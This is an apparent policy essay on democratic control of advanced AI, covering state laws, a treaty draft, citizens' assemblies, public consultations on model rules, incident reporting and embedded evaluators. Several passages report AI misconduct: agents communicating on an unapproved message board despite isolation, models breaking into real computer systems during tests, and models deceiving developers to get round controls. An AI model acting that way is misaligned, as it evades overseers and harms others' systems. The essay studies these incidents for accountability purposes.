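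*How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism* (Ko and Stroud, 2026) argues that the order has already discouraged legislators. In Utah, a Republican's bill on safety and transparency passed its committee unanimously, then failed after federal officials and companies opposed it. In Arizona, a proposal to label misleading synthetic media stalled after the order. Ko and Stroud took part in the early discussions there, so they know the case well but are not neutral about it. Most bills fail, so these two cases don't prove that the order was the cause. Still, the Brennan Center's claim that the order is little more than theatre seems too confident, since the Justice Department has now joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law.

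The administration's case for uniform rules is reasonable. California has about 12% of the American population, but its legislature can set rules for companies whose models are used nationwide, and Texans cannot vote its members out. Whether to allow AGI is a national question, which Congress is better placed to answer. But that supports a federal statute, and in its order the administration asks states to give way before Congress has enacted one. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, half of voters would let states regulate until Congress acts, another 20% would let them continue indefinitely, and 16% would bar them altogether. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) reports that voters trust states over the federal government on AI by more than three to one, though Public Citizen campaigns for strict AI laws.

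### Asking a court to stop AGI

Public Citizen, along with other nonprofits, has also sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity.

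The plaintiffs can argue that they are asking a judge to enforce a law that elected legislators passed. California's unfair competition statute is deliberately broad and lets judges order a company to stop an unlawful or unfair practice. But since a ballot measure in 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property, which is difficult when the main harm is a future catastrophe. The legislators who wrote the statute were also thinking of cheated customers and competitors, so it is hard to argue that they decided whether anyone may build AGI.

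Courts have disagreed about similar claims over climate change. In *Urgenda* (2019) the Dutch Supreme Court relied on the rights to life and private life to order the government to cut emissions by at least a quarter from their 1990 level. In *Juliana v. United States* (2020) a federal appeals court in California dismissed a case by young people because it thought a plan to phase out fossil fuels was a matter for Congress and the president. A suit to halt AGI would raise the same difficulty, because a judge can stop five companies but cannot stop a sixth that nobody has sued, negotiate with China or set up an inspectorate. The suit could still be useful if it forces the companies to disclose evidence or embarrasses Congress into voting.

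### Everyone affected

Even a unanimous U.S. Congress would represent only about 4% of the world's people. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. For example, a town should consult the village downstream before it dumps waste in the river. The political scientist Robert Dahl discussed the principle in 1970 as a way to decide who belongs in a democracy.

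Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the all-affected principle, taken literally, would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything, because almost any decision might affect almost anybody. A narrower principle gives a say only to those whom a law binds. The two principles differ greatly when applied to superintelligence. An American law permitting it would bind nobody in Kenya, but Kenyans could die in a resulting catastrophe. An American ban could also deprive them of a cure for malaria. The all-affected principle therefore supports giving Kenyans a say, however they would vote.

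There is no world electorate to ask whether AGI should be built. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes a global consultation, held mostly online because a worldwide citizens' assembly would take years. Governments could learn from it what people outside the leading countries fear and want, but no government would have to follow it.

In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts assess evidence about AI without prescribing policy. The Dialogue gives all member states, including Kenya, a place to discuss AI governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can make binding rules, and both deal only with non-military AI, but they could prepare for a treaty by helping governments agree on the facts.

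### A treaty to halt AGI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty on superintelligence shows how far an agreement between governments could satisfy the principle. It would restrict research and forbid training with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, together worth about $640,000, would have to keep their chips where inspectors could monitor them.

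The United States and China would lead the coalition. Together they have about a fifth of the world's population, and of the two, only Americans elect their government. Other countries could refuse to join, but by then the two would have written the main terms. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise drafted much of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It promised countries without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology, and nearly every state eventually joined. A treaty on AGI would have a better claim to other countries' consent if it promised them a share of the benefits and a vote on ending the halt.

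Ratification would involve elected representatives, at least in democracies. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators who vote. If all 100 voted, 34 could block it, and those 34 could represent 17 states with about 7% of the population. A president could avoid this by seeking an ordinary majority in both houses of Congress, as with many trade agreements, or by acting alone. Acting alone would be quickest but hardest to defend, because the halt would affect the whole economy and the next president could end it just as easily. Chinese citizens would have no comparable way to accept or reject the treaty.

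International inspectors would answer to the coalition, not to the people they inspected. Their inspections need not violate rights under national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows foreign inspectors into American factories, and the law Congress passed to implement it generally requires officials to get a warrant if the owner refuses entry. A treaty on AGI could include the same requirement.

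Withdrawal from a treaty restricting AGI is harder to arrange. A treaty that no country could ever leave would bind future generations, but if a country could leave overnight, it could train a forbidden model the next day. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that justify leaving. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Presidents have also taken the United States out of treaties without a vote in Congress, so a president could withdraw from an AGI treaty without any new democratic decision. A longer notice period, with inspections continuing until it ended, would give other countries time to respond. Congress could also require its own approval for withdrawal, though a president might contest that in court.

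Under the draft, members could also act against a country outside the treaty that tried to build superintelligence, with measures ranging from sanctions and sabotage to military force. That country's citizens would face coercion under rules their government had rejected. Supporters can reply that its project would endanger everyone else without their consent. This reply is persuasive if there is strong evidence of a superintelligence project, but much less so if inspectors have found only an undeclared data centre. An independent body should therefore have to review the evidence before anybody uses force.

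The research ban would also conflict with American law. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court held that an international agreement could not deprive the wives of American servicemen abroad of a jury trial, because the government cannot escape the Bill of Rights by making a treaty. A promise to China would therefore not let Congress forbid a scientist to publish an algorithm if the First Amendment protected its publication. Negotiators could avoid much of this conflict by restricting large experiments and leaving theory and publication free. But eight H100s would probably have been enough to develop half of the innovations that Barnett studied, so a treaty with these exemptions might delay superintelligence by fewer years.

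## Public participation in writing the rules

A legislature that allowed AGI would still have to decide how much risk a developer may take and what a model must refuse to do. It could seek considered public advice on these questions from mini-publics, which are small groups of citizens chosen by lot. AI companies have also begun to consult the public directly.

### How a mini-public works

Most mini-publics go through five steps:

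1. Selection by lot: the organisers invite thousands of randomly chosen people.
2. Balancing: usually only a small share accept, and they tend to be better educated and keener on politics than average. The organisers draw the members from these volunteers so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and education.
3. Evidence: experts and campaigners with opposing views brief the members and answer their questions.
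4. Deliberation: members discuss the evidence in small groups, with a moderator who stops a few people from dominating.
5. Recommendation: members vote on proposals and publish their reasons.

A citizens' jury may have two dozen members, and a citizens' assembly may have a hundred or more. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll, in which several hundred people answer the same questions before and after a discussion. Reber (2025) objects in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* that such polls give citizens no chance to write proposals together.

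Small panels can miss minorities. If members were a simple random sample, a jury of 24 would have a 29% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population. For an assembly of 100, the chance would be 0.6%.

The best-known successful citizens' assembly was in Ireland, where 99 citizens considered the country's constitutional ban on abortion in 2017. Of those voting, 64% favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. Parliament called a referendum in 2018, and 66% of voters chose to remove the ban. Governments can also disappoint their assemblies, as in France, where President Macron promised to pass on the climate proposals of 150 citizens "without filter", but his government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them.

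### How much power passes to the public

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) ranks processes by how much power an authority, such as a company, hands over. It borrows the idea from the levels of automation in self-driving cars. Its example is a set of rules on how AI may persuade people.

| Level | What the public process does | What happens to the rules on persuasion |
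|---|---|---|
| L0 | nothing | the company writes them alone |
| L1 | informs | the company interprets the public's recommendations as it likes |
| L2 | specifies | the public's rules take effect as written, unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance |
| L3 | binds | the rules take effect and the company has no veto, provided they are feasible |
| L4 | initiates | a binding process starts automatically when some condition is met |
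| L5 | governs itself | public bodies with checks and balances also decide when and how to hold such processes |

A high level is not enough, because a binding decision by badly informed or unrepresentative people could do more harm than advice from the same people. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess the quality of the process, whether the authority can bind itself, and whether the public trusts the result.

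The scale suits companies better than parliaments. Moving power from a chief executive to a representative group of citizens is clearly a democratic gain, but the gain is not clear when the power comes from an elected parliament, because voters can dismiss a parliament but not citizens chosen by lot.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to help write the principles for training a chatbot. Anthropic already used constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the results of using a list supplied by the public.

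The 1,002 participants matched American adults in age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. After the organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that training could not satisfy, 275 statements remained.

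Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. The organisers then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. The cut-off was 0.723, equivalent to about 85% support in each group. If one group were twice the size of the other, a statement backed by 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one would have the support of about 83% of all participants, but it would score only 0.57 and fail.

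The organisers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models that differed only in their principles, one with the public's list and one with Anthropic's. The two lists shared about half their ideas, but the public put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people.

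The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, including disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

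Ovadya and colleagues place the project at L1. The organisers set the agenda, and participants could not propose, for instance, that Anthropic stop building larger models. Anthropic was free to ignore the result, though it later used one of the public's principles, on disability rights, to train a model for its customers. If the company had fixed its criteria for merging, rewording and rejecting statements beforehand, the process could have reached L2.

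### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a consultation with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant read between five and 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking, but did not vote on the Model Spec itself.

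A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches participants' views. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

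OpenAI's researchers used AI to help turn these disagreements into proposed changes, and internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, although many participants wanted this, and it postponed a decision on erotica for adults.

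The refusal is defensible because participants judged one answer at a time, and a single tailored message looks harmless even though millions of them might swing an election. But participants could not reply to that argument, and OpenAI did not ask them whether its proposals matched what they meant. This is also L1. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) confirms that the company's staff approve the final text.

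### Forums, dialogues and assemblies

*People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a November 2025 deliberative poll on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. Cohere, Meta, Microsoft and three other companies took part. The lab ran the process, and outside groups checked the briefing materials for balance. Participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial matters, but were more open to it if a person had to approve each action before it became final. In its announcement, the lab did not name any product that changed as a result, and the companies could ignore the advice, so the forum also belongs at L1.

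The Collective Intelligence Project chooses the topics for its Global Dialogues, in which people around the world answer questions and react to one another's views online. Its accounts of 2025 differ. *Democracy and AI* counts six rounds and over 10,000 participants, while *How the World Lives with AI* counts seven rounds and more than 6,000. The first reports that 58% thought AI could make better decisions for them than their local representatives. The second gives 37% for a similar question and reports that 58% trusted chatbots more than elected representatives. These findings differ so much that anyone using them to shape policy would need to check the published data.

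The organisation says that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the results, mainly to question their assumptions and plan tests of models. It does not name a rule that any of them changed. The dialogues are L1 at most, because each user can choose which results to act on.

Citizens' assemblies on AI have so far been mostly small. In late 2024 a patients' organisation convened an Irish jury of 24, which called for strong laws on AI in healthcare (The Irish Times, *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, 2025). In November 2025 a university centre in Lausanne brought together 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland, who made 20 proposals (EPFL AI Center, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026). No legislature had to respond to either group, so both are L1. An Irish parliamentary committee has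 twice recommended a national assembly on AI, most recently in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Whether participants know enough

Critics doubt that ordinary people can judge a technology they barely understand, and the 2023 experiment partly supports them. In a trial run, people who knew nothing about generative AI gave unusable answers, so the organisers excluded such people from the main study. At the time, only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. A mini-public can include such people because it teaches its members first, which takes days instead of minutes.

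Deliberation can change minds. In 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues gathered more than 500 American voters to deliberate over a long weekend. Among Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the country legally fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats' support for some expensive new programmes also fell. But discussion among like-minded people can make their views more extreme. Cass Sunstein and two colleagues had like-minded people in Colorado discuss climate change and other topics in groups of about six, and liberals became more liberal and conservatives more conservative. Mixed groups, balanced briefings and moderators seem to matter more than discussion itself. Neither experiment shows that people's new opinions were correct.

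### Whether so few people can speak for everyone

Despite sampling error, even a small random assembly will usually reflect a clear public majority. If 60% of the public would support a proposal after studying it, a random assembly of 100 people has a 97% chance of producing a majority for it, and an assembly of 40 has an 87% chance.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a harder problem in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Assembly members' opinions may differ from those of the public they are supposed to represent once they have studied a subject for months, and everyone else is asked to defer to them. This is a good reason not to let an assembly make law, but a much weaker objection to the Irish procedure, in which the assembly advised, parliament chose the question and voters decided.

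### Whether companies consult for show

Critics call it "participation washing" when an organisation collects people's views to look good but gives them no power. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites a review that found most participatory AI projects only inform or consult people. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) similarly criticises projects that gathered the views of under-represented groups but gave them no say over the finished model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that AI companies have not meaningfully adopted these methods and have little incentive to share control.

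Ovadya and colleagues reply that early experiments build skills that more powerful processes will need, and that sharing some decisions may harm a company less than losing trust or having regulation forced on it. They also want governments to regulate. Their best evidence that a company can bind itself is Meta's Oversight Board, because Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts. They rate those rulings L4, although the board's members don't represent the public and its broader policy advice is only L1.

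The record since 2023 mostly supports the critics, since the company consultations on AI described here have all stayed at L1. OpenAI deserves credit for admitting that it rejected some popular proposals, because outsiders can then criticise its reasons. A company could go further by announcing in advance which kinds of recommendation it would adopt and on what grounds it could refuse the others.

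### Whether majorities will overrule minorities

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Collective Constitutional AI lets a majority of participants set principles for everyone. The software found only two groups of participants, and a statement would fail if either group disliked it. This scoring rule partly answers the objection, but a religious minority of 5% spread across both groups could unanimously reject a statement without stopping it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) warns more generally that combining everyone's preferences into one training signal can erase minority views.

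In OpenAI's follow-up study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), for example, participants wrote criteria for good answers to particular prompts. With AI's help, the researchers reduced these to at most four compatible criteria per prompt. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. One participant wanted the answer to include the relevant Islamic context, but the short list omits that request. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the dominant views, and they also published the full lists.

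A mini-public can reduce the danger by requiring more than a simple majority and by publishing dissents. Neither measure replaces constitutional rights. If an assembly recommended that chatbots refuse to discuss a minority religion and parliament made this law, a court should still strike it down.

### AI as moderator and note-taker

AI could make deliberation cheaper and let more people take part. McKinney identifies eleven uses for AI in *Integrating artificial intelligence into citizens assemblies*. Translation and help with writing may be the most valuable, because debate favours people who already know how to argue in public. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Sharoff on using AI to turn everyday experience into clear arguments.

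AI can also mediate. In experiments that Tessler and colleagues published in 2024, with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants wrote their opinions on a political question, and a Google DeepMind model drafted statements the group might accept. Participants criticised the leading draft and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their opinions moved closer together afterwards.

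However, a vague statement can win everyone's agreement by leaving out what they disagree about. Bias in a summary is also hard to detect. Reber points out that researchers know much more about evaluating translations than about evaluating summaries of political debates, which should reflect every opinion. He directs research for a project that is examining language models for political bias before assemblies rely on them. Until there are reliable ways to detect such bias, assembly members should see the original comments beside any AI summary and be able to correct it. When the subject is AI regulation, a company that the rules would affect should not supply the only model.

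### A citizens' assembly on acceptable risk

Regulators already decide how much danger the public must tolerate from other industries. Since 2001 Britain's safety regulator has treated the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its yearly probability is above 1 in 5,000. Experts chose that number. For frontier models, a parliament could ask citizens to propose one, under a statute with six parts:

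1. The question: how high a yearly chance of an AI disaster that kills at least 1,000 people should a licensed model be allowed to pose, and what should the regulator do when experts disagree about the chance? Members may answer "none", which would in effect prohibit such models.
2. The members: 120 people chosen by lot, with pay and childcare, balanced by their initial opinion of AI as well as by age, sex, region and education.
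3. The evidence: five weekends of briefings that developers and their critics prepare jointly. Members can call their own witnesses, and an independent evaluator summarises confidential test results.
4. The deliberation: mixed groups with moderators whom neither the government nor any AI company employs. Members answer a questionnaire before and after, as does a comparison group that does not attend.
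5. The recommendation: each member secretly writes down the highest risk he or she would accept. The assembly recommends the highest level that at least 80 of the 120 accept, and dissenters publish their reasons.
6. The answer: within 90 days parliament must debate the recommendation and hold a recorded vote on it. If it rejects or changes the number, it must publish its reasons.

Suppose 40 members would accept a risk of at most 1 in a million, 50 would accept at most 1 in 5,000, and 30 would accept at most 1 in 1,000. The recommendation would be 1 in 5,000, because 80 members would accept a risk that high.

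The regulator then asks five expert panels to estimate a new model's yearly risk, and they answer 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The middle estimate, 1 in 10,000, is within the limit. The average, about 1 in 450, is far above it because the highest estimate dominates. Whether the regulator should use the middle estimate or the average depends on how cautious the public wants to be, so knowing more about AI would not settle the question. Members could understand this choice in an afternoon, and their answer would go out of date more slowly than a technical threshold.

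The assembly would be at L1, since parliament could reject the limit it recommends. It would reach L2 if parliament had to vote against the limit within the 90 days to stop it from taking effect. Parliament should probably not give the assembly more power than that, because members chosen by lot never face an election. The German-speaking region of Belgium has had a similar system since 2019, in which a permanent council of citizens chooses topics for assemblies and the regional parliament must explain why it rejects any recommendation.

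A government that expected an unwelcome answer might never convene the assembly, so the statute should require a new one every three years, and sooner if tests reveal a dangerous ability that the previous members did not consider. The recorded vote also makes it harder for the government to avoid the issue. A minister can fill a written reply with polite generalities, but people in each constituency can see from a vote how much risk their representative was willing to accept for them.

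## Holding regulators and developers to account

A legal limit on risk achieves nothing unless somebody finds out when a company exceeds it and can make the company stop. In an influential 2007 article, the political scientist Mark Bovens described accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a company or an agency, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or the voters. It works as a chain with four links:

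1. Information: the forum learns what the actor did.
2. Justification: the actor has to explain and defend it.
3. Judgment: the forum decides whether the conduct was acceptable.
4. Consequence: an actor that behaved badly pays a fine, loses a power or has to stop.

Most tools of AI regulation supply only one or two of these links.

| Tool | Main link it supplies | What it lacks on its own |
|---|---|---|
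| Published safety plan | information | nobody has to decide whether the plan is good enough |
| Incident report | information | the agency that receives it may do nothing |
| Whistleblower protection | information that managers would rather hide | somebody still has to investigate |
| Legislative hearing | justification | a committee can rarely punish anyone |
| Independent audit | judgment | an auditor cannot impose a fine |
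| Lawsuit by an attorney general | consequence | the attorney general must first learn of a violation |

On 30 September 2026, METR's president described the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents to a Senate subcommittee (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The hearing let senators question someone whose organisation had investigated the attack, but they could not order OpenAI to change anything without passing a law.

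### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have laws that combine several accountability measures. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) was the model for the amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats much of the same wording but also requires annual audits, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as a significant step beyond the other two laws.

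All three cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety plans and audits from 2028 |
| Large developers must publish | a safety plan, and a summary of risk assessments with each new model | the same, with the plan "in detail" | the same, plus a redacted audit report |
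| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone may soon die or be badly hurt | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower section | yes | none, though general state law applies | yes |
| Independent audit | none | none | every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | the same as New York |

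The most useful provision in each law makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own safety plan. The state can then enforce a promise to test every model for biological dangers before release, for example. But a company can protect itself by promising less. The Illinois audit doesn't fix this, because the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own plan, not whether the plan would prevent a disaster.

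The theft of model weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the best American model but had not yet hurt anyone, none of the three laws would clearly require the developer to report the theft. This is a serious flaw, because the state would most want to know about the theft before the thief used the model.

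It is harder to say whether the Hugging Face attack counts as an incident. Nobody died, but METR found that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate were communicating on a message board OpenAI had not approved. An incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. Lawyers could argue about each part of that definition. Requiring a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's computers would be much clearer.

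The penalties are small. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or about $15 million for a company of that size. The penalty clauses for failing to report or publish also name only large developers, although smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties.

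A developer might also challenge the published risk summaries as compelled opinion. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe how the Ninth Circuit blocked a similar Californian law on the risks that online services pose to children. Confidential reports to a regulator are probably safer from such a challenge, but citizens cannot read them.

### What the public still cannot learn

All three laws exempt incident reports from public records requests. They also exempt reports on the risks of models that a company uses only internally, which may be its most capable models. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, though they generally have to describe what kind of information they removed and why.

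The public will get yearly summaries of incidents from California, New York and Illinois, with the companies' names removed. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's a year after that, so there is no official count yet of what developers have reported. The summaries will also reveal little about the regulators. Suppose a company warns California's Office of Emergency Services that a model has been deceiving its engineers, and the office files the warning away. The law requires the office to review the report but not to do anything else, and gives it no power to stop the model. Voters could not learn from a total of "three incidents" whether officials had neglected one of them.

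Legislators could supervise the regulator on the public's behalf, but only if they see the reports. SB 53 allows officials to pass reports to the legislature and the governor but does not require them to. If officials had to show every report to a small bipartisan committee, elected representatives could notice if the agency did nothing, and the details would still be kept from attackers.

Enforcement has barely begun, because two of the three laws are not yet in force. The Los Angeles Times (November 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A lawsuit can also bring out information and a company's justification for its conduct, because a judge can order the company to produce documents and its managers to testify.

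The laws' definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer need not assess what might happen if a federal agency lawfully used its model for surveillance or war.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some AI companies have started to let outsiders see far more than these laws require. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because criminals or competitors could use some of it, so it would let experts examine the material and report their conclusions.

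Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out that it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. In November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

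| | METR's October review for Anthropic | METR's embedded team at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | an internal risk report | similar to an employee's | within a scope agreed with each |
| Can the company stop publication? | yes, but it did not | no | no, but it can request a delay |
| Can the company remove material? | yes, but it removed nothing | yes, if the material is confidential | yes, if the material is confidential |

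The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, predates the embedded team's terms. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, mainly because the models were not capable enough. But examples left out of the public version made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is good evidence that outside access matters, because people who read only the public report would have had too favourable an impression of the monitoring.

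In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's embedded team could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

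How a company words its public statements can also matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with that number, but "roughly two" would have told readers more. A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

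Preparing material for outsiders can itself reveal problems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems during tests, and found three. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic staff noticed a set the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

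### Whether a contract can replace a legal power

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and also argues that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given METR.

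The evidence since then only partly supports the first complaint. METR's reports contradict Anthropic on important points, which a friendly evaluator could have avoided. The complaint about revocable authority is much stronger. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, even if it never does so consciously, and a company in serious trouble has the strongest reason to end the arrangement.

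On 27 November Liam Byrne, the chair of a British House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), replying for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, declined to provide the unredacted report because the missing information could help other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The company's fear of helping competitors is reasonable, but its refusal means that elected representatives have to trust conclusions whose main evidence they cannot read. The company under examination also decided which evidence to withhold.

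Illinois gives auditors a legal right to all the materials they reasonably need, but they will be weaker than METR's team in other ways. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, who checks compliance instead of estimating how dangerous the models are. The state is entitled only to a redacted copy of the report.

Anthropic's chief executive has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom American regulators place in large banks. These supervisors have a legal right to see a bank's records and can start proceedings that force it to change. But such powers are effective only if supervisors use them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

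Contracts are still worth having, since METR was inside Anthropic within weeks of the company's promise, while Illinois's first audits will not start until 2028. But a contract mostly supplies information, and the other parts of accountability require law. A statute could guarantee the evaluator access, forbid the developer from dismissing the evaluator without a regulator's consent, and require the evaluator to send the regulator its full report. The developer could still ask for redactions in the public version, and the regulator would decide whether each was justified.

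### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. All three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

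The public evidence is not enough to decide between the two accounts. Both could be partly true, if the researchers shared something they should not have and the company punished them more harshly because the recipient was an evaluator.

SB 53 would have protected some of the disclosures the researchers might have made. Its whistleblower section covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which may well include safety researchers. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must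 prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Illinois has a similar list of recipients, but its section does not shift the burden of proof in this way.

METR is not on either list. These sections would protect an employee who took a serious concern to the attorney general but not one who took it to METR, even if the company had invited METR to look for such problems. California's general whistleblower law also focuses on reports to public bodies and managers.

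A short list of permitted recipients makes sense, because a right to give trade secrets to any nonprofit would also protect employees who help spies. Legislators could instead add state-approved evaluators to the list and require them to store what they receive securely. Companies could still discipline employees who sent model weights or customers' data, which an evaluator seldom needs to understand a warning.

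### Regulatory capture

A regulator with more power and information may still end up serving the companies it regulates, a condition called regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Opponents of AI licensing fear that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic will do the same.

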